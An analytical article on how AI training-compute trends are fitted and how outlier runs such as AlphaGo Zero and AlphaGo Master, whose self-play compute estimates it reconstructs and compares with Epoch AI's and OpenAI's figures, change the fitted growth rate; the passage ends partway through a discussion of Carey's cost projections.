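# AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and other outlier training runs in compute trend analysis

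## How a compute trend is fitted, and how one run can change it

Training an AI system means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system's outputs suit the task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or a multiplication. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a table of notable models, in which the largest estimate is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Forecasters plot such totals against publication date, fit a line, and extend it to estimate the size of future training runs.

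AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are programs for the board game Go that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017. They have been outliers on these charts because analysts long recorded them as using far more compute than any earlier run. Both learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and most of their compute went into simulating the games that produced their training data.

### Counting the operations

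Some developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills its database, gives two main methods for estimating the rest. The first is to count operations. Passing one training example forward through a network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many. For an ordinary language model, the total comes to 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data, where an example is one token (a word or a piece of one).

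The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100 processors. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed 30% of peak speed the run comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Some older sources give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

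Where a developer discloses little, the errors can be much larger than 1.4x. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its estimate for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports, is speculative. A point can therefore lie far from a trend because the run used an unusual amount of compute or because the estimate is wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the operations that generate a system's training data, which make up most of the total for a system that learns from its own games.

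### Why forecasters track it

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gave a practical reason for tracking compute. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute, and only compute is easy to quantify. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) added that compute has been "astonishingly regular over time", which makes it attractive to extrapolate.

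Training compute matters partly because it is related to what AI systems can do. In a 2024 analysis of compute growth, Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models' performance over the previous decade came from increases in scale. Erben and colleagues point out that compute also tracks cost, and that developers and outsiders can estimate it before a model is deployed. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The growth rate of compute therefore also affects how many models will cross that legal threshold, and how soon.

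Compute is less closely tied to capability than these uses might suggest. Erben and colleagues describe a strong correlation between compute and how well a language model predicts the next word, a weak one between compute and scores averaged over many tasks, and no reliable relation for any single task. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A compute trend is best read as a forecast of one input to AI progress, the one that is easiest to measure.

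### From a growth rate to a straight line

If compute multiplies by a constant factor g every year, then after t years it stands at

C = C0 × g^t

where C0 is the starting value. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line:

log10 C = log10 C0 + t × log10 g

The slope, log10 g, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which compute grows each year. If compute grows 5x a year, the slope is 0.70.

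A linear axis would not work here, because the models in Epoch AI's table of notable models since 2010 range from about 10^14 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On a linear chart one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 would be about four centimetres from the bottom, GPT-3 well under a millimetre, and AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, about a nanometre.

Taking the logarithm of compute makes the chart easier to read, and it also helps the fit statistically. Errors in compute estimates are multiplicative, so a 3x error is the same width on a log scale for a small run as for a large one. The last few giant runs would almost entirely determine a line fitted to the raw numbers. The logarithm removes most of their outsized influence, but not all of it.

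The standard method is a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithms of compute that makes the sum of squared vertical distances as small as possible. Write y for log10 of compute and t for the date. The fitted slope is

slope = Σ (t − mean date) × y / Sxx

where Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from their mean. Each run's y thus enters with a weight that depends on its date alone. Runs near the mean date get almost no weight, early runs get a negative one and late runs a positive one.

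Many people find a doubling time easier to picture than a slope. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 5 this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. This matches the current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, which lists growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

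The fitted growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models since 2010 gives 4.7x a year in its results table, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x (the page's headline figure is 4.4x). "Notable" is a broad category that includes models that are highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, are historically important or are widely used. The sample therefore mixes very large runs with small academic ones, and the line accounts for only 60% of the variance. A narrower sample includes only frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines as those among the ten largest by training compute at their release. An even narrower sample includes only record-setting runs, each larger than every run published before it. Narrowing the sample brings it closer to what forecasters care about, but leaves fewer points, so each one has more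 influence on the slope.

### Outlier, leverage and influence

Statisticians distinguish between outliers, leverage and influence, which are easy to confuse when one point sits far above a trend. *Influential Points*, a lesson from a Penn State regression course, defines an outlier as a point whose vertical value departs from the trend of the others. By its definitions, a point has leverage if its horizontal value, here its date, is extreme, and is influential if it unduly changes the results of the fit, such as the slope.

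In the lesson's examples, twenty points lie close to a line with a slope of 5.12. Adding an outlier near the middle of the horizontal range barely changes the slope, to 5.04, but raises its standard error from 0.20 to 0.36. Adding a point at the far end that follows the trend also changes the slope only slightly, to 4.93. Adding a point that is both at the far end and well off the line lowers the slope to 3.32, and the share of variance that the line accounts for falls from 97% to 55%.

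For a fit against a single variable, Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, gives leverage as

h = 1/n + (t0 − mean date)² / Sxx

where n is the number of points and t0 the date of the point in question. Nothing about the size of the run enters. The rule of thumb in the lecture slides *Unusual and Influential Data* joins the two ingredients: influence on the coefficients equals leverage times discrepancy, discrepancy being how far out of line the point is.

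For the slope of a compute trend an exact version exists, and it is short enough to use by hand. Suppose an analyst has fitted a line and then adds one more run, at date t0. Let d be that run's distance above the old line, in log10 units. Then

change in slope = (t0 − mean date) × d / Sxx

with the new run included in both the mean date and Sxx.

This follows from splitting each run's y into its value on the old line and a leftover. In the slope formula for the enlarged data set, the values on the old line give the old slope. The old runs' leftovers contribute nothing, because least squares makes them sum to zero and have no correlation with the dates. The only remaining term is the new run's leftover, d, times its weight. This holds however far the other runs lie from their line.

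The distance d is measured from the line fitted without the run, because a point with leverage pulls the line towards itself. Its distance from the line that includes it is therefore too small, only 1 − h times d. OnlineStatBook, an introductory statistics text, also measures the residual from the line fitted without the point when it illustrates influence.

The slope formula also keeps the sign of a run's distance from the mean date, so an unusually large run steepens the trend if it comes after that date and flattens it if it comes before. Leverage squares the distance, so it is the same for runs equally far before and after the mean date.

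### A constructed example

In this invented example, developers publish one training run every half year. Every run except the one at year 6 lies exactly on a line that grows 5x a year, a slope of 0.699. The year-6 run is 22 times the line's value, so d = log10(22) = 1.34. Three analysts fit a log-linear trend to the same history but use different windows.

The first works at year 6 and has data from year 0 onward. That makes 13 runs with a mean date of 3, and Sxx is 45.5. The large run is the latest one, three years after the mean:

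change in slope = (6 − 3) × 1.34 / 45.5 = +0.089

The slope rises from 0.699 to 0.787, and 10^0.787 is about 6.1. This analyst reports growth of 6.1x a year.

The second works at year 12 and uses everything since year 0. The mean date of these 25 runs is exactly 6, so the first factor in the formula is zero and the slope stays at 5x. The outlier still raises the whole line by 1.34/25, or 0.054 log units, which makes every fitted value about 13% too high. It also adds scatter to data that had none, so a conventional 95% interval for the growth rate now runs from about 4.7x to 5.4x.

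The third analyst, also at year 12, regards the early years as out of date and starts at year 5. That leaves 15 runs with a mean date of 8.5, and Sxx is 70. The large run now comes near the beginning:

change in slope = (6 − 8.5) × 1.34 / 70 = −0.048

The slope falls to 0.651, which is about 4.5x a year.

| Window | Runs | Mean date | Sxx | Change in slope | Fitted growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
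| Years 0–6 | 13 | 3 | 45.5 | +0.089 | 6.1x a year | 4.6 months |
| Years 0–12 | 25 | 6 | 325 | 0 | 5.0x a year | 5.2 months |
| Years 5–12 | 15 | 8.5 | 70 | −0.048 | 4.5x a year | 5.5 months |

The same run can steepen a fitted trend, flatten it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the window begins and ends. There is therefore no general answer to whether outliers inflate the growth rate. In practice, the window usually ends on the date of the analysis. An outlier that makes growth look fast when it is new will make growth look slow some years later if the analyst keeps moving the start of the window forward.

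Routine screening for leverage would not catch this. Chen gives the traditional cut-off for a leverage point as twice the average leverage, which is 0.31 for the first analyst's 13 runs. The large run's leverage is 1/13 + 9/45.5, or 0.27. Its date is unremarkable because it is just the last in a series of evenly spaced runs. The problem comes from d. The run also stands out less on a plot than it should, because it has pulled the fitted line up. It lies 22 times above the true line but only about 9 times above the first analyst's line.

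Because d is a logarithm, a better compute estimate would change the fitted growth less than one might expect. If the first analyst learned that the large run had used half as much compute as recorded, it would still lie 11 times above the line and the fitted growth would still be 5.9x. If the run had used ten times as much compute as recorded, it would lie 220 times above the line instead of 22, and the fitted growth would be 7.1x. The fitted growth would return to 5x only if the estimate were reduced by close to the full factor of 22.

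The conventional interval gives some warning. For the first analyst it runs from about 4.7x to 7.9x, which does include the true rate. Bootstrapping, which Epoch AI used in its 2024 analysis, gives a different kind of warning. The analyst draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and refits the line each time. With 13 runs, any given run is missing from about 35% of the samples, and in this example each of those would return exactly 5x. Neither method changes the central estimate, though, and the central estimate is what people tend to quote. (Robust fitting methods, which give distant points less weight, do change it.)

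Two large runs close together distort a fit more than one does, and there were two in 2017. Suppose the run at year 5.5 is also 22 times above the line. The effects of the two runs add, and the first analyst's fit rises to 7.3x. Checking for influence by deleting one run at a time will then underestimate the problem, because removing either run alone still leaves a rate of 6.3x or 6.5x. The fit returns to 5x only when both are removed.

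A run in the middle of the window can also change a kinked fit, even though it cannot tilt a single straight line. Analysts who suspect a change of pace often use this kind of fit, which has two log-linear segments with different slopes that meet at a break date. If the second analyst's 25 runs, with the one outlier at year 6, are fitted with a break at year 6, the outlier pulls the line up at the break. The fitted growth is then 5.6x a year before the break and 4.4x after it. The underlying growth was 5x a year throughout, so the apparent slowdown comes entirely from one run.

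The real data behave similarly. When Epoch AI fitted a single line to frontier models released between 2010 and May 2024, it got growth of 5.26x a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 5.30x without them. Both systems date from near the middle of that period, so even very large values for them could barely change the slope. In a kinked fit with its break at the start of 2018, growth after the break was 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without them. Epoch AI wrote that the pair "single-handedly warp the trend", which is fair for the kinked fit but not for the single line. Some slowdown remained when both systems were left out, unlike in the constructed example.

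## How much compute the two Go systems used

DeepMind did not publish the training compute for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaGo Master, so the numbers on compute charts are outside estimates. DeepMind's paper on Zero contains almost everything needed to calculate Zero's total but very little about Master, so analysts have had to scale Master's figure from Zero's. Zero's total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP including the games the system played against itself, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP without them.

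### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a program that began with random play and learned only from the rules and its own games. Its single neural network takes the board position and recent history as input, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win.

To choose a move during self-play, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path through moves already in the search tree. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the average value of each move along the path. After the last simulation,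 the program converts the visit counts for each move into new probabilities, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities. The program uses the new probabilities to pick its move, then searches again from the next position.

Every position in a finished game becomes a training example with two targets, the search's move probabilities (π) and the eventual winner (z). The weight updates reduce this loss:

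loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction of the winner, p its move probabilities and θ its weights. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, discourages large weights. The network learns to predict the result of the search, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

Game generation and weight updates ran in parallel. The best network so far produced games 25,000 at a time, while the optimiser drew mini-batches of 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the updated network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

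DeepMind ran this procedure twice. The smaller run lasted three days, produced 4.9 million games and trained a network of 20 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that carries the input around them. That network beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The larger run lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games and trained a network of 40 blocks on 3.1 million mini-batches. Its network beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Compute charts show the larger run.

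### From the published inputs to two totals

The calculation starts with the cost of evaluating one position. A typical layer in this network applies 256 filters at each of the board's 19 × 19 = 361 points, and each filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 points in 256 channels. At two operations per connection, one layer costs

361 × (3 × 3 × 256) × 256 × 2 = 4.26 × 10^8 FLOP

Forty blocks have 80 such layers, so one evaluation costs about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP.

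*Compute-intensive models*, an older table of Epoch AI's estimates, lists 46,400,244 parameters for the network in a copy from 2025. One input layer, 39 residual blocks with 256 filters and the small output layers have exactly that many weights, which supports the width of 256. The "40 blocks" therefore seem to include the input layer, and counting 40 full blocks overstates the compute by about 2%.

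For self-play, one multiplies games, moves per game, evaluations per move and the cost of an evaluation:

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate of 200 moves per game comes from general statistics on Go, not from DeepMind. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* use 200 in one place and 211 in another. Using 211 gives 3.3 × 10^23, while the total in that table is 3.41 × 10^23.

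For the weight updates, one multiplies mini-batches, positions per mini-batch and the cost of an evaluation, with a factor of 3 to include the backward pass:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

Self-play took nearly 500 times as much compute as the weight updates. Generating one position required running the network 1,600 times. The optimiser then used each position about 1.1 times on average, and each use took as much compute as three evaluations of the network, which comes to about 3.3 evaluations per position. Dividing 1,600 by 3.3 gives a ratio of about 490. This ratio hardly depends on the number of games or the size of the network.

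### How far off the self-play total could be

The estimate of 3.2 × 10^23 is probably too high because it simplifies in several ways. The program resigned games it was clearly losing, except in 10% of games, which it played to the end as a check. After each move, the search may also reuse simulations from the part of the tree below that move, which remains valid. If these count towards the next 1,600, the program needs fewer new evaluations. Some simulations also reach the end of a game, where the rules decide the winner and the network isn't needed.

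The estimate of game length could be wrong in the other direction, because human players stop when the result is clear, while a self-play game without a resignation continues until both sides pass or it reaches the limit of 722 moves.

The total also leaves out the games used to test new versions of the network. In the larger, 40-day run, 3.1 million updates produced about 3,100 new versions, and 400 test games for each makes 1.24 million games. These add only 4% to the self-play compute, but that is about 20 times the compute of the weight updates. The total also excludes the three-day run, which used about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the same method, or 8% of the larger run. DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings for the 40-day run, so one could argue for including it as development compute, but the usual practice is to count only the final run.

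None of this would change the order of magnitude much. If resignations halved the number of moves and tree reuse halved the evaluations per move, self-play would still use about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 120 times the compute used for the weight updates.

### Checking the total against hardware

AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run involved about 1,500 searches running at once. The program played 4.9 million training games, and Silver and colleagues give its thinking time in self-play as about 0.4 seconds per move. At that speed, one machine would take more than 12 years to play that many games of 200 moves each. Press reports in 2017 made the run seem small. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* relayed an Agence France-Presse account that gave the same number of games and days but said Zero had only four processing units. Silver and colleagues do mention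 four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips), but the trained program used them to play its matches.

David Silver, who led the project, told Agence France-Presse that with AlphaGo Zero "algorithms matter much more" than people tend to assume. That is a fair comment on how strongly the system played on a four-chip machine, but it would be misleading as a description of the training run.

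The thinking time also allows a rough check of the operation count. A search with the 20-block network takes 1,600 × 1.7 × 10^10, or 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP. Doing this in 0.4 seconds requires about 68 trillion operations a second. A first-generation TPU could perform about 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so if each search had a four-chip machine to itself, the chips ran at about 19% of their peak. That is believable for a search that sent positions to the network in batches of only eight. For the 40-day run, the note in *Compute-intensive models* uses 0.8 seconds per move, presumably because the network is twice as deep, and gives a total of 4.9 billion seconds of playing time. Over 40 days, that equals about 1,400 machines working continuously.

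Two later replications give a more independent check because their developers reported the training hardware. In 2019, Facebook researchers published ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of DeepMind's method. They had trained its 20-block network on 2,000 V100 processors for nine days. At an assumed 30% of peak speed, that comes to 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about twice the 2.7 × 10^22 that the counting method gives for DeepMind's 20-block run and roughly 800 times the compute used for weight updates in that run. The two totals agree as well as one could expect, given the assumption about chip utilisation.

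David Wu developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street. It also learned from self-play with tree search, but with several improvements to the method, and it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors. If these were V100s at 30% of peak speed, the run used at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the ELF total. Much of the self-play compute DeepMind used was therefore avoidable, and a Go system of similar strength two years later would not have stood out on a compute chart.

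### AlphaGo Master's figure and date

AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It uses the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind first trained it on human games, gave it handcrafted input features, and used rollouts (fast simulated games played to the end) to help judge positions. Silver and colleagues do not report the number of self-play games, the length of the training run or the hardware for Master.

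*Compute-intensive models* gives Master's training compute as 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP and calls the figure "a guess" in an accompanying note. The guess is based on the two systems' similar architecture and power consumption, and on how long Zero took to match Master. Zero reached Master's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, after about 25 to 30 of its 40 days of training. That is roughly 60–75% of the run, which would be 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^23 of Zero's 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP.

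The reasoning is weak at two points. Master had a head start from human games, so it may have needed less self-play than Zero to reach the same strength. And although the two systems played on the same kind of four-TPU machine, that is not evidence of how many chips trained them. Master fits Epoch AI's "speculative" label, which covers estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. That label carries a 31-fold margin in either direction, so the interval would run from about 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Master may not have been an outlier even with self-play included.

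Which date to assign Master is also uncertain, although the facts are not in dispute. The spreadsheet behind the 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues dates it to January 2017, when it played its online games. Epoch AI's later tables date it to 19 October 2017, one day after Zero. Both October dates refer to the same work, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* on DeepMind's website on 18 October and Silver and colleagues published in *Nature* on 19 October. Epoch AI does not always use publication dates. It lists AlphaGo Fan, the first version, under October 2015, the month of its match against the European champion Fan Hui.

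On a chart where compute grows 5x a year, the trend more than triples in nine months. Moving Master from January to October 2017 therefore cuts its distance above the trend by a factor of more than three. The later date also removes Master from any list of record-setting runs. In January it would have set a record that Zero broke in October, but a date of 19 October puts it one day after Zero, which used more compute.

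### Epoch AI's revised figures

For years, Epoch AI's data placed both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) described them as the first two models to pass that threshold, with more than ten times the compute of any predecessor. The next model of similar size in their data was Google's chatbot Meena, in 2020. They found no later game-playing system above the threshold.

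The table on Epoch AI's page about compute growth since 2010 now has very different numbers. A copy from November 2026 lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. For comparison, the figure for GNMT, the translation system that Google published in September 2016, is 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| System | Earlier figure (FLOP) | Multiple of GNMT | Revised figure (FLOP) | Multiple of GNMT |
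|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 × 10^23 | 52 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 0.10 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2.0 × 10^23 | 30 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.05 |

The revision moves Zero from far above every earlier run to fifth place. GNMT, AlphaGo Lee, a large Google vision model and an image classifier from Google's neural architecture search now rank above it. Master ranks tenth among the models published up to its listed date, below even AlphaGo Fan. The first model in the table to exceed 10^23 FLOP is now AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, from October 2019, two years after Zero.

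Epoch AI does not appear to have published a reason for the new figures. Its *Changelog* covers changes to the database's documentation up to July 2025 and has no entry on the Go systems. Epoch AI probably applied the general counting rule in its guide to estimation, which does not mention self-play. That rule gives the total compute for weight updates, and Zero's new figure matches this total to two significant digits. Master's new figure is about half of Zero's, so it still seems to depend on a guess about how much training Master needed relative to Zero.

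The database's structure is a further hint. A March 2026 copy on DataHub has a separate column for compute used to generate synthetic training data. Self-play games would fit there, since the model produces them for its own training. But this is an inference, and the column's description does not mention games.

### Whether the same rule applies to other game systems

Some other systems that learned by self-play also have low figures, as expected if Epoch AI now leaves out self-play as a matter of policy. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. AlphaZero evaluated about 800 positions per move, so a 200-move Go game would take 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP with a network the size of the 20-block one. The listed total would cover only about 40,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 in each iteration, so AlphaZero's figure cannot include its self-play.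 KataGo's entry is 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, up to 80 times lower than an estimate based on its hardware, and probably leaves out self-play as well.

AlphaGo Lee does not fit this pattern. Its entry is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, three times Zero's, although its networks had only 12 convolutional layers each. By the counting rule, a weight update on one position in such a network takes about 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP, so the listed total would be enough for 120 billion of these updates. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the earlier system trained on 30 million games. To reach the listed total, DeepMind would have had to train on every position in those games about 20 times, compared with 1.1 times for Zero. The figure more likely comes from an estimate of chip time, which would also include self-play.

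The same is probably true of AlphaStar, which the table lists at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind trained 12 AlphaStar agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. If each TPU was a board capable of 420 trillion operations a second and ran at a third of its peak, the total is 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, within a factor of two of the table's figure. The table lists 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play, without a breakdown to show which operations that includes.

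Epoch AI seems to have revised its compute estimates for some of these systems but not others, so some comparisons between them mean little. In the current table, AlphaStar has 170 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, but it would have only about a third of Zero's compute if both totals included self-play. A trend fitted to this table mixes two definitions of training compute, and the difference between them can be larger than several years of growth.

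### Should self-play count?

The main argument for excluding self-play is that it makes training runs more comparable. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled, and nobody counts the work of labelling them as part of its training compute. The same is true of producing the text that language models learn from. Zero generated its own examples by computer, so including self-play compares one system's learning with another's learning plus data collection. Counting only weight updates gives similar totals for two similar networks, one that learns Go from human games and one that learns it from self-play.

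This narrower count is clearly right for one of DeepMind's own experiments. To compare network designs, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had already played, and no one would count all the compute used to generate those games toward each network. The two kinds of operation also differ in practice. The weight updates in the main run used 64 GPUs. *Compute-intensive models* lists the hardware as first-generation TPUs, which handle forward passes in 8-bit arithmetic and were not designed for training. Adding the two kinds together treats low-precision operations as equal to more demanding ones, and Epoch AI's rules make no adjustment for precision.

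I do not think these points are enough to justify the low figure for Zero itself.

The four networks could learn from existing games only because Zero had already played them. Zero had no such games to start from, so each new version of its network needed games played by a slightly weaker one. The search improved the network by turning its initial move choices into better moves for it to imitate. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator" inside the training loop, so it is part of the learning algorithm as well as a source of data.

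Counting only the weight updates leaves out most of the compute that the run used. If DeepMind had run 16 simulations per move instead of 1,600, with the same number of games and updates, the weight-update total would still be 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. But the run would have used about 99% less compute, and the program would presumably have been much weaker.

Human games also could not replace self-play. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on games from an online Go server. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training.

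Whether to count the computation used to play the games depends partly on what the trend is for. Someone studying how much computation a network needs to absorb a given set of examples can reasonably count weight updates alone. Most forecasters want to know how much computing developers will commit to a single training run, so their total should include the games. For that purpose, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP is the better figure for AlphaGo Zero. The same choice now arises for language models, which generate many attempted answers during reinforcement learning.

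## OpenAI's 2018 trend, which ended with AlphaGo Zero

Many early forecasts of AI progress took their growth rate from a single chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the analysis in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The chart's heading, "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero: 300,000x increase in compute", contains the other number that people remember from it.

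### How OpenAI built the chart

The chart shows 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. They deliberately left out important work that needed little compute. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, so OpenAI listed it in an appendix with other low-compute results instead of on the chart.

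Amodei and Hernandez counted operations for most systems and estimated the rest from chip time, usually assuming 33% of peak speed. Where they could use both methods, the results were close. For AlexNet, counting gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 0.0058. They checked most estimates with the researchers who had built the systems, and aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3.

OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's analysis, preserves the original wording and a more precise figure of 3.43 months for the fitted line, so the later change to 3.4 looks like rounding. A doubling every 3.4 months is growth of about 11.5x a year. A later addendum to OpenAI's analysis extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, close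 to Moore's law.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results on the chart from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. By 2016 and 2017, new methods could spread work over far more hardware, and OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible public example of this. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

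OpenAI's appendix has no calculation for AlphaGo Zero. Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the figure as 1,860 petaflop/s-days in a footnote to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). That fits the headline, since 1,860 / 0.0058 is about 320,000. In FLOP it is

1,860 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 1.6 × 10^23

OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, is half the 3.2 × 10^23 calculated from the numbers of games and searches in DeepMind's paper. The difference is within OpenAI's stated margin of error. The estimate must include self-play, because the weight updates alone would come to only 7.5 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.5 × 10^20 operations.

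### What AlphaGo Zero did to the growth rate

The simplest test is to calculate doubling times from pairs of systems. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later. A 320,000-fold increase is 18.3 doublings, which gives

61 / 18.3 = 3.3 months

The largest earlier system with a published calculation is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, which OpenAI put at 79 petaflop/s-days. That is about 14,000 times AlexNet, or 13.7 doublings in 48 months:

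48 / 13.7 = 3.5 months

Leaving out AlphaGo Zero cuts the headline increase from 300,000-fold to 14,000-fold but barely changes the doubling time. A line from AlexNet through GNMT reaches about 1,040 petaflop/s-days by October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used 1.8 times as much, so by this measure it was hardly an outlier.

GNMT is an uncertain reference point, however. Google had described a research model trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so its training run should have been 10 to 100 times larger, or 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez used the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, as the multiplier.

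A two-point comparison is also cruder than OpenAI's fit to all 15 systems, because it ignores the systems in between and an error in either endpoint directly affects the result. The appendix gives figures for 11 of the 14 systems besides AlphaGo Zero, enough for a rough version of the fit. The calculation below uses those 11, dated by when their papers first appeared, and AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

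A line through the 11 systems without AlphaGo Zero has a slope of 0.99, or growth of 9.8x a year. AlphaGo Zero lies 31 times above this line, so d = log10(31) = 1.50. With it included, the mean date is 2.59 years before AlphaGo Zero's and Sxx is 32.5. By the formula for adding one run to a fit,

change in slope = 2.59 × 1.50 / 32.5 = +0.12

| Systems in the fit | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
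| All 12 | 12.9x a year | 3.3 months |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 9.8x a year | 3.7 months |
| Without DQN | 10.0x a year | 3.6 months |
| Without either | 7.5x a year | 4.1 months |

AlphaGo Zero lies far above this regression line but close to the line through AlexNet and GNMT. Those two systems used about 10 and 15 times as much compute, respectively, as the regression predicts, so the line through them follows the largest training runs rather than the middle of the data.

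The table also shows that DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, affects the fit about as much as AlphaGo Zero does. DQN used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, less than a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total, so it hardly meets the rule that a system should have used a lot of compute for its time. Its very small run early in the window steepens the trend, just as AlphaGo Zero's very large run does late in the window.

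Even without either system, training compute doubled every 4.1 months, just over a sixth of the two years in Moore's law. AlphaGo Zero affected the level of the trend more than its slope. It was the largest run, and anyone who extended the trend from it started about 12 times above the line fitted to all 12 systems.

### How Carey and Garfinkel read the trend

In a piece AI Impacts published in July 2018, Carey asked how long anyone could afford such growth. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute rises tenfold in slightly less than a year. The cost of a given amount of computation was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The difference had to come from larger budgets, and Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

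(His formula has a small slip. It takes the number of years per tenfold increase, 0.97, where it needs the number of tenfold increases per year, 1.03. With that corrected, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his deadlines forward by a few months.)

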